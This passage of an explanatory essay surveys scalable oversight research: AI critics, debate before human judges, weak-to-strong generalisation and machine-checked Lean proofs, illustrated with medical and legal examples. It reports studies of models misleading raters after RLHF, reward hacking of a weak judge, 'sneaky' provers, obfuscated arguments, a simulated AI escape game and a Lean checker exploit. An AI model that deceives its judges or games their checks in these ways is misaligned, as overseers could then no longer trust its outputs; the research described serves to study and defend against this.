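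People can also judge less independently when they all read the same AI critique. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four people rated a conference paper based on one AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial on one paper proves little, but agreement among reviewers is weaker evidence when they have all read the same critique.

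What the AI shows people also affects how much they rely on it. In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking facts in AI-written text. The assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, confidence and explanation. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence, which fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification.

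Jain and colleagues combined human and AI ratings based on the AI's confidence and got better results than from using either alone. If a hospital did this by accepting the AI's rating whenever the AI was confident, a person would evaluate only the remaining cases, and the hospital could not truthfully say that a person had judged every output.

### Wrong answers that look right

Many chatbots learn partly from human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A system trained to win approval might learn to make its mistakes harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this had happened. They gave people three minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about a long passage, and ten minutes to judge each program written by another model.

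The training improved accuracy little or not at all, but people approved more of the wrong outputs. The share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task and from 47% to 70% in another. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests people tried.

These numbers are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but Wen and colleagues' figures are not a reliable guide to how strong that incentive is in ordinary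 training.

The same incentive applies to an AI critic that learns from human ratings, because it could earn a good rating with a persuasive but false criticism. The bugs that McAleese and colleagues inserted provide some protection, because raters had a description of the bug and could see whether the critic had found it. Developers can't use this protection when nobody knows what the errors are.

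### When the system is much more capable than its overseer

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how much harder oversight becomes as the gap in ability grows. Language models played both the overseer and the system it was overseeing in four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among them.
- In debate, a judge chooses between two models arguing for different answers.
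- In the code game, an inspector looks for a hidden flaw that another model has put into a program.
- In the escape game, a monitor tries to stop a simulated AI from breaking out of a company.

The researchers used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If an overseer has rating *G* at a game and its opponent has rating *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*H* − *G*)/400</sup>).

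An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time, one 200 points behind wins about 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins about 9%. Each rating applies to a particular game. A model's general ability, which the researchers measured separately, affects its rating much more at some games than at others.

A developer could try to close a large gap in steps. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee a still stronger one. Each step is easier than closing the full gap at once, but all of them must succeed. If each of three steps works 80% of the time, all three work only 51% of the time.

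Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success for a 400-point gap in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game. It was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the code game and 9.4% for the escape game. The debate result is only slightly better than chance, because a judge choosing at random would be right half the time. In general, success became less likely as the gap widened.

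No people took part, so these numbers don't measure how often a human overseer would succeed. The games were also simple, and the models deceived their overseers because the researchers had instructed them to. Many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a human. The effect of greater ability depended on the task. In the code game, it helped the attacker more than the inspector, mainly because stronger models more often produced flaws that worked. In the other three games, it helped the overseer more. Developers should therefore prefer forms of oversight in which a more capable overseer gains more than a more capable opponent does.

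### Better systems without better judges

Weak-to-strong generalisation is meant to make the AI system reliable even though the human remains a poor judge. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on labels from weak models, which stood in for human supervisors. They hoped that a strong model would infer the task from the imperfect labels and do it better than its supervisor, but it might instead learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes.

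They measured success by comparing the strong model with its supervisor and with the same strong model trained on correct labels:

share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the strong model trained on correct labels is right 90% of the time, and the student is right 75% of the time, the student has recovered half the gap between the other two. GPT-4 typically recovered half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it on language tasks. The share rose to nearly 80% with an added training method that encouraged GPT-4 to make confident predictions. Results were much poorer when the task was to predict which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, which is closer to how developers train chatbots to behave well.

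Even if this worked perfectly, the human supervisor would catch the same share of errors as before. She also could not confirm that it had worked, because calculating the share recovered requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues warn that future systems may copy human mistakes more readily than their models copied weaker models' mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, finds that the main limits come from the weak supervisor and from what the training rewards. A hospital that relied on such a system would therefore have to justify it by testing its error rate, as with the Swedish screening programme, rather than by having a doctor approve each output.

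### Who is doing the evaluating

The table applies the three questions for any review aid to each method, and adds who does the evaluating.

| Method | Effect on catches and false overrides | Independent of the system? | Can the human act in time? | Who evaluates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Unknown, since Christiano and colleagues tested it without people | No, copies of the system answer the parts | Yes in training, if people can keep up with the questions | The human at first, then increasingly the AI |
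| Recursive reward modelling | Unknown, since Leike and colleagues proposed it without testing it | Only if the helpers make different mistakes | Yes in training, if the helpers save enough work | The human rates the results, and AI helpers do more of the checking each round |
| Questioning a chatbot | Accuracy rose, but the experiment measured neither rate | No, the same chatbot answers every question | Yes for short questions | Mostly the human |
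| AI critics | More catches and more false criticisms | Partly, and less so if the critic and the system share a model | Yes, if there are few enough criticisms to check | The critic finds errors and the human filters them |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | None, because it does not help the human review outputs | No, the system learns from its supervisor's labels | It gives her no extra time | Nobody, unless someone tests the system separately |

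AI critics are already in everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI developed an automated code reviewer because AI systems produce more code than people can check thoroughly. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that the tool reviewed every proposed change to the company's internal code and that more than 80% of developers' reactions were positive. But a positive reaction does not show that a comment was correct, and the rate does not account for bugs the reviewer missed. The reviewer and the system that writes the code are also part of the same model, so they may well share blind spots. Trębacz warned that developers could come to rely on the reviewer too much.

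*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) nevertheless finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. It may count only methods more elaborate than a code reviewer. It also reports no known research on how *human* oversight could keep up with the volume of code and experiments that AI now produces.

A developer who approves a code change because the AI reviewer found nothing wrong is relying on the reviewer not to miss errors. OpenAI tested CriticGPT by deliberately inserting errors into code. It could measure how safe this reliance is by inserting errors again, this time counting how many both the reviewer and the developer miss.

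## Debate between AI systems before a human judge

An AI critic can miss an error or report one that does not exist, and the person reading its criticism may be unable to tell. Debate lets the criticised system reply. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two equally capable AI systems argue over a question in short statements, while a person decides which has given the most true and useful information. One system can win only if the other loses, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

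### From a diagnosis to a prescription

Suppose a man has a fever and a widespread rash. System A diagnoses an allergic reaction to the antibiotic amoxicillin, and system B diagnoses measles. The doctor has the man's full medical record but no time to read it. B points out that a nurse noted the rash on Monday, a day before the hospital first prescribed amoxicillin. A replies that the man was already taking it because another clinic had prescribed it the week before. B replies that the clinic prescribed a different antibiotic. The doctor opens the clinic's prescription to check which drug it was.

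If the drug is amoxicillin, A wins, although the prescription does not prove that the man is allergic and the doctor has not checked his vaccinations or exposure to measles. She relies on B to have raised its best objection. If that one fails, the objections B left out would presumably fail too. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur cannot evaluate the moves but can count the final score, and the winner is probably the better player.

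A debate of this kind stays short because it follows a single line of argument, and a system that switches to another line loses. A system can also claim that a question is too hard to answer, and the judge should reward the claim if the system can defend it against its opponent.

Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. People, or a model trained to predict their rulings, would reward the winner, so the systems would learn to give answers they could defend. After training, a system could answer questions without any debate. Debate can therefore improve a doctor's own judgement only if the systems still argue in front of her.

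### What a limited judge could decide in theory

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to work out which questions a limited judge could decide with the help of a debate. They modeled the human judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Such a program can answer some questions alone, probably more if someone gives it an answer to check, and probably more again with each added round of argument. If the number of rounds can also grow polynomially and both debaters play perfectly, the program can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

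Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can save the judge work. Suppose system A claims there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are actually 78,498. It must say how many there are in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to its total. Since the total is wrong, at least one figure is too, and system B points to it. A then splits that half the same way. After about 20 rounds, the systems disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done about 20 additions and one test instead of a million tests.

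The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best move, and that the judge applies the rules without error. The evidence must also be genuine and available. Irving and colleagues point out that debating a coin toss is useless if nobody reveals the coin.

They present the result as an analogy, because people are not error-free programs. A judge may favour whatever she already believes, or have to rule on terms she does not understand. Someone who knows no advanced mathematics might see that a conclusion follows from three statements both sides accept, but she could also miss a flaw hidden in the wording.

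"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with a simple image program as the judge. The program identified handwritten digits from six pixels and was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because the program had to choose between only two digits in the debates, instead of ten.

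### Judges who could not read the story

To test debate with people, researchers need debaters who know more than the judge, which is easiest to arrange by withholding information from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used questions that had one right and one wrong answer and were about science fiction stories. The human debaters, mostly from a university debate team, could read the story and show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could not read the story. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

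Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the sessions with a single adviser. They saw only about 3.5% of the story in a typical debate. Single advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. If half the single advisers argued for the right answer, judges rejected it in about 12% of those sessions.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate did not help. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a single adviser. GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence than people did and was bad at deceiving judges, which made a dishonest single adviser easier to catch. Among the human debates that ended in a wrong ruling, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46%, and the judge had missed a clear argument in 38%.

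In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters on similar questions. Their strongest debaters wrote 16 drafts of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with neither. For AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

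AI judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive. This supports debate as a training method, because training a system to win approval is likely to make it more persuasive. But the judges depended on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a lying debater could invent another version of the story.

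These experiments are a good model of a doctor who has no time to read a 300-page record, but a poor model of a radiologist who can see the whole scan and can't tell what it means.

### When nothing is withheld

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared the two situations, using AI models as judges on nine tasks, including reading, mathematics, logic and science. Debate led to more accurate rulings than a single adviser who argued for a randomly chosen answer. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only on reading tasks where the judge could not see the text. When the judge was instead less skilled than the debaters, debate helped little or not at all, and the weakest judge did better without it. On the reading tasks, judges did best when they could read the text themselves.

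Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the stronger model argued for the answer it chose itself, as it would in practice. Judges caught many more of its errors when a second model argued against it than when it advised them alone. But they also rejected more of its right answers, and overall they were no more accurate. On the text-only tasks where nothing was withheld, the stronger model chose the right answer 84% of the time, so each one-point rise in the percentage of right answers rejected cancelled out a rise of about five points in the percentage of errors caught.

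Two studies tested human judges on real-world claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with either mainstream or sceptical views judged claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people to choose between two statements on subjects such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers withheld no text from the judges. The table shows how often judges were right without help and then with it.

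| Experiment | What the judges lacked | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | The story | about 50% → 74% | about 50% → 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | The story | about 50% → 80% | about 50% → 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Expert knowledge | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
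| Carro and colleagues | Expert knowledge | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

In Carro and colleagues' main debate experiment, 92 people gave an answer, read a debate and answered again. Of the 54 who were wrong at first, 19 (35%) changed to the right answer, while 4 of the 38 who were right (11%) changed to the wrong one. People who questioned a single adviser became no more accurate, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

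Even after the debate, people were right only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy before the debate was low partly because the researchers had balanced the sample so that about half held a mistaken belief about the subject. But Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, answered about 85% of the questions correctly without seeing any debate. A person who simply accepted its answers would have done much better than one who judged the debate herself.

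Combining several judges' rulings improved accuracy somewhat. When Carro and colleagues put judges of the same debate into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups were right 65% of the time. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further.

Debate was less reliable with AI judges. It improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This may explain part of the pattern.

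### Arguments too long to refute

In 2020, the researcher Beth Barnes described a problem in debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could make a long argument with many steps. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither could say with confidence which step contained the mistake. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

Suppose system A supports a diagnosis by adding up 200 small clues from a patient's record, each with its own weight. System B has good evidence that the diagnosis is wrong but cannot tell which weights are wrong. If the doctor accepts any argument in which B cannot point to an error, A can win with a false argument by making it long enough. If she rejects all such arguments, she will also reject some long arguments that are correct. The prime-counting debate avoids this problem only because B has unlimited computing power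 and can always find the half with the error.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) sets out rules under which an honest debater can win with limited computing power. The drawback is that the debaters must write out the entire argument in a form a person could judge. For a change to a computer program, this would mean documenting how and why every part works.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the debate short by giving the two systems different jobs:

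1. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a probability that it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The systems debate that smaller claim in the same way, until they reach one that a person can judge.

If neither system can find a flaw, the estimator wins. In the diagnosis example, B would no longer have to find the bad weights. It could give low probabilities to many of the 200 clues, and A would have to show that a particular probability was too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power. They have since corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

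Under these rules, an honest prover can be sure of winning only if it can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. If it cannot find one, the rules reject its claim even if the claim is true. They therefore protect against wrong outputs but cause more false overrides.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces this method with simpler rules that work for every question, not just on average. It gives the example of a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose A says that 66 of 99 papers support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so A is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A paper drawn at random from the 66 has about a one in four chance of exposing this, and ten draws have about a 95% chance.

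If A says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake could reverse the result, and B would have to check all 50. Under Li and colleagues' rules, A loses if B instead shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. They also prove that no debate method can do substantially better if it uses the human judge only to answer yes-or-no questions. Debate may therefore be unable to establish a correct diagnosis that is only narrowly supported by a long list of weak clues.

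### Training answers to be easy to check

Most of these experiments used existing AI models without training them to debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested debate training on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as the judge. A model that trained without an opponent soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its answers got worse. With a critic arguing against it, the judge stayed accurate for longer, and training recovered 45% of the performance gap. But the critic could also learn to fool the judge unless the researchers constrained it.

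*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) trains a model to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions to school mathematics problems from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, learns two roles. It earns rewards in the helpful role for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convince it.

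As training went on, people with little time to check the solutions judged the helpful ones more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. The game therefore lowered their false override rate for an honest model, but also their catch rate for a dishonest one. A developer would release the helpful version, but a user could not tell from a clear solution which kind of model had written it. Making solutions clear conflicts with making them as accurate as possible, and the training needed problems with known answers, which are missing where people most need help checking.

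### What the doctor or judge has gained

Debate can help people judge answers they could barely evaluate on their own. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study went from guessing to being right 84% of the time. But they could do this only while an opposing debater was there to point things out, and their rulings would still add errors if they always had the final say over a more accurate system.

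In the rash example, the doctor judges one fact for herself, the name of the drug on the prescription. For the rest, she depends on system B having searched thoroughly for the weakest point in A's case. She is still deferring, but with better reason than if she had heard only from A. That reason is weaker if A and B are copies of one model, since neither will challenge an error about measles that they share. Her hospital can measure how good the reason is by running debates on old cases with known outcomes and counting how often doctors choose the right side.

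A radiologist would gain much less from a debate about a REDMOD warning. She could confirm that the software had measured a certain texture and that the measurement was above its threshold, but not that such a texture means cancer. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge drawn from a great many examples may have no short explanation. A debate could still help her judge whether the developer had tested the software on her type of scanner.

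Two AI systems debating before a bail judge could establish that an arrest on the defendant's record belongs to another man, and she could check this and disregard the risk score. They could not establish whether the defendant will offend if she releases him, because nobody can observe that yet. Courts already rely on opposing advocates, and critics complain that the more skilled or better-funded side has an advantage. Two copies of the same AI system would remove that imbalance, but they could not observe the defendant's future conduct any more than the lawyers can.

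Debate does help the decision-maker give a better account of the decision afterwards. The doctor can tell her patient what the main objection to the diagnosis was, how she checked it and what she found.

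## Answers that carry a proof anyone can check

A doctor who judges a debate still has to trust that the opposing system looked for the weakest point. Some answers don't require that trust, because they come with a proof that a person or a simple program can check directly. The check works equally well if the system that produced the answer is dishonest or far more capable than the person checking it.

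### Multiplying two numbers

In September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic, which makes Claude, used Claude to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number, which meant finding the two smaller numbers that multiply to give it. Claude adapted existing software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), and the search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing, according to Eisele (2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). The success came from computing capacity rather than a new algorithm (Newsroom America, 2026, *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears*). In 2020, factoring a number 20 digits shorter took tens of thousands of machines a few months (Schneier, 2020, *RSA-250 Factored*).

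Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, prints the number and its two 135-digit factors, so anyone can check the result by multiplying the factors. A laptop does this in an instant, though it would take 18,225 single-digit multiplications by hand. The last digit is easy to check without a computer, since both factors end in 9 and 9 × 9 is 81, so the product must end in 1, as RSA-896 does.

Multiplying the two factors catches every wrong pair and never rejects a right one, so the check has a catch rate of 100% and a false override rate of zero. A check like this cannot add errors, however accurate the system is. Any program that multiplies large numbers can run the check, so it doesn't depend on Claude.

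Even in mathematics, some answers don't come with such a check. Anyone can check a proposed round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once, but if a system answers that no such trip exists, nobody knows a short check that works for every map. Many outputs that are hard to review also claim that something is absent, such as a report that a scan shows no cancer or that a summary leaves out nothing important.

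### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. The author writes a formal statement of the claim, then a proof. A small program, the kernel, tests each step of the proof against fixed logical rules and accepts or rejects it. A simple example would go roughly like this:

1. The author defines a whole number as even if it equals 2 × *k* for some whole number *k*.
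2. The formal statement is that if *m* and *n* are even, *m* + *n* is even.
3. The proof uses the definition to write *m* as 2*k* and *n* as 2*l*, then concludes that *m* + *n* = 2*k* + 2*l* = 2(*k* + *l*), which is even.
4. The kernel confirms that the definition permits the first step and that an earlier theorem permits the last one. If the proof had ended with 2(*k* + *l*) + 1, the kernel would have rejected it.

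The check gives the same result whether a professor or an AI system wrote the proof, and the reader does not need to follow the proof. But she does need to know what it assumes. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits got the proof checker Lean to accept an absurd proof of the theorem. For one strange request, the logical definition of Lean's text-cutting function gave an empty text, while the compiled version gave the whole text. The "proof" combined the two results to show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement follows.

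The proof relied on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and the kernel was not at fault. A standard command that lists a theorem's assumptions revealed the reliance on the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days. A careful reader would still run that command on any proof from a stranger, and preferably also a second checker written by other people.

### Two very long proofs

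Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him about a year to repair. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete proof in Lean, and Anthropic published it in September. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* quotes some of the guidance a researcher gave the agents, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority."

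The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians contributed to the original proof. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean version of the proof in October.

| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Classification of finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Human proof | 129 pages, building on earlier work | About 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles |
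| Time the AI agents took | 11 days | 24 days |
| Length in Lean | 13 million lines | 43.1 million lines |
| What people did | Wrote the one-line goal and occasionally suggested priorities | Engineers and mathematicians directed the agents |

Reading the Lean proof of the classification at one line per second would take about 16 months without a break. Checking by computer is much faster, but the Fermat proof still takes almost six hours to compile on a machine with 96 processor cores, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. Anthropic also checked the Fermat proof with a second kernel, written by other programmers in a different language.

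Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, compiled Anthropic's code himself. To look for cheating, he had an AI agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, then inspected the hundred or so lines it found (The Next Web, *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*). Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that Wiles was right, so he learned more from the result about what AI can now check than about Fermat's theorem.

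Axiom found mistakes in its work on the classification. Most were minor, but it had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. The theorem is true but its published proof was wrong, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. Axiom's team proved it another way, which they describe in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

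### A true statement that misses the point

The kernel can establish that a statement follows from its assumptions, but not that it is the statement its author meant. Suppose someone asks an AI system to factor RSA-896 and to prove its answer, and writes this formal statement:

There are whole numbers *p* and *q* such that *p* × *q* = RSA-896.

The system answers that *p* is 1 and *q* is RSA-896 itself. The kernel accepts the proof because the statement is true, but the author has learned nothing. The statement should have required both numbers to be greater than 1. With that condition, the kernel would accept only the real factors.

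A missing condition does less harm when it makes the statement false. If someone left the word "positive" out of Fermat's Last Theorem, 0<sup>3</sup> + 1<sup>3</sup> = 1<sup>3</sup> would be a counterexample, so no valid proof could exist. During Anthropic's run, one agent approved a minor theorem that did not require a certain map to respect the group structure. Another agent objected, and the first agreed that the theorem was false as written. If nobody had noticed, the agents would have wasted time trying to prove it.

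The meaning of a statement also depends on its definitions. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (Van Doorn, 2019) stated the classification in Lean seven years before Axiom proved it. The statement takes only a few lines, but it refers to several kinds of groups and to 26 exceptional ones, and a mistake in defining any of them would change the theorem. Someone who wants to know what Axiom proved needs to read those definitions, but can skip most of the 43.1 million lines.

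Theorem names can also mislead readers. The Fermat proof includes theorems named after mathematicians such as Ribet and Mazur, but proves only the special cases it needs. Its documentation warns readers not to cite them as the general theorems. Despite these restrictions, the final result is the full theorem, because Anthropic confirmed that it matches the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. Axiom made this kind of comparison easier in a later project, a Lean version of a 7,500-page reference work on geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* explains that permanent tags link each Lean entry to the text mathematicians already know.

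### A dose calculator with a perfect proof

Programmers have used tools like Lean to verify compilers, operating systems and cryptographic libraries, as Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes. They write a specification of what the software should do and prove that the software meets it for every possible input. This is much stronger than testing, but the specification can still be wrong.

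Suppose the correct dose of a drug is 10 mg per kilogram of body weight, up to a maximum of 500 mg, but the specification omits the maximum. An AI system writes a dose calculator and proves that it meets the specification for every weight. A child who weighs 20 kg gets 200 mg, which is right. A man who weighs 80 kg gets 800 mg, which is 60% above the maximum. Testing the calculator on a children's ward might never reveal the mistake, because the maximum matters only for patients who weigh more than 50 kg.

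The proof also does not cover what happens outside the program. If a nurse weighs the child in pounds and enters 44, the calculator will correctly multiply 44 by 10 and recommend more than twice the right dose.

A pharmacist who reviews this specification is in a much better position than the radiologist reviewing a REDMOD warning. She doesn't need to know Lean to read "10 mg per kilogram" and ask about the maximum. She could also ask for a proof that no dose exceeds 500 mg, which would fail for the faulty program and expose the mistake. But she has to think to ask about the maximum, and if she doesn't, every patient over 50 kg is at risk of an overdose.

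### Why a diagnosis or a sentence has no such proof

To prove that REDMOD's warning about a patient is right, someone would need a formal statement, such as "this man has pancreatic cancer", and facts that imply it. The scan does not supply those facts, because the same texture can appear in a patient without cancer. A proof, like a debate, could establish what the software measured but not whether its warning was true.

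People also disagree about what sentencing is for. A program could prove that a sentence minimises expected harm, but only by assuming a risk estimate and a view of how bad each kind of mistake is. Whoever wrote a formal definition of the "correct" sentence would be taking a side in that disagreement, and no proof could show that they had chosen well.

Laws and clinical guidelines also use words such as "reasonable" that have no exact definition. This is often deliberate, since it lets judges and doctors deal with cases nobody foresaw. A formal version would be easier to check but might handle those cases badly.

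### The parts that can be checked

Most medical and legal outputs nevertheless contain parts that a simple program, or a person with a reference book, can check.

| Part of the output | How to check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, such as a dose or a total of risk points | Repeat the calculation | Whether the formula is right |
| Drug interactions | Look up every pair of drugs in a database | Whether the database and the patient's drug list are complete |
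| Quoted sources | Search the source for the exact words | Whether the passage supports the conclusion, and what the output left out |
| Statutory limits | Compare the sentence with the legal maximum | Whether a sentence within the limit is just |

Computers suit this work because it is tedious. A patient who takes ten drugs has 45 pairs of drugs to check, and a tired doctor could easily skip a few. Some checks still depend on a disputed fact. If an offence carries up to five years, or eight for someone with a previous conviction, a program can check a seven-year sentence only after someone has established whether the conviction on record belongs to the defendant.

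Secrecy can prevent even a simple check. A defence lawyer in Virginia could add up the points on her client's worksheet, but Eric Loomis's lawyer could not do the same with COMPAS.

Automatic checks reduce errors but make it harder for a human reviewer to improve on what remains. Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong, and automatic checks remove half of those errors without rejecting anything correct, so the error rate falls to 2.5%. Before the checks, a reviewer who catches and repairs 40% of errors improves the results if she overrides fewer than 2.1% of correct outputs. After the checks, she must override fewer than about 1%. She may also catch fewer than 40% of the remaining errors, since the checks have already removed the easiest ones.

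If a summary of a patient's record shows a green tick because every quotation in it is genuine, a busy doctor may assume the diagnosis has been checked too. It would be safer to put a tick beside each quotation and mark the diagnosis as unchecked.

### Who answers for a proof nobody has understood

Mathematicians relied on work they had not checked long before AI. Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics* includes the roles of trust and consensus among the themes in the history of the classification of finite simple groups. Having someone to answer for a proof is valuable, but it does not make the proof correct. Every article in the classification had authors who could answer for it, yet a faulty argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem was still published.

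A person who announces a machine-found proof can take responsibility for a good deal without understanding the proof. She can read the formal statement and its definitions, inspect the list of assumptions, and run the kernel to check the proof. Since she can carry out these duties, it is fair to criticize her if the statement turns out to mean something other than what she announced. But she cannot explain *why* the theorem is true, which mathematicians usually also want to know.

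Some people therefore do more than check the proof by machine. When Claude improved a bound concerning the Riemann zeta function, Anthropic had two of its mathematicians validate the paper and write a short account for experts, alongside a formal proof. *Formalization of Erdős problems* describes another case, in which mathematicians finished their own proof before having ChatGPT write the Lean version. They could explain the argument themselves and used Lean to confirm it.

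Mathlib's rules also require contributors to understand what they submit: "it is essential that you understand all the content written by an AI". Nobody can yet claim to understand the whole Fermat proof. Mathlib has good reason to require more than correctness, because people must maintain and reuse what it accepts. When Anthropic moved the Fermat proof to a newer version of Lean, 19% of its 29,511 proof files needed individual repair. Such repairs are easier for someone who knows what the files are for.

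An error in a dose calculator can injure someone directly, which an error in a theorem seldom does. If the 80 kg man falls ill after taking 800 mg, the hospital can use the proof to show him that the program followed its formula exactly. The person who approved the specification still owes him an explanation of why the formula had no maximum, because she could have read it and noticed the omission.
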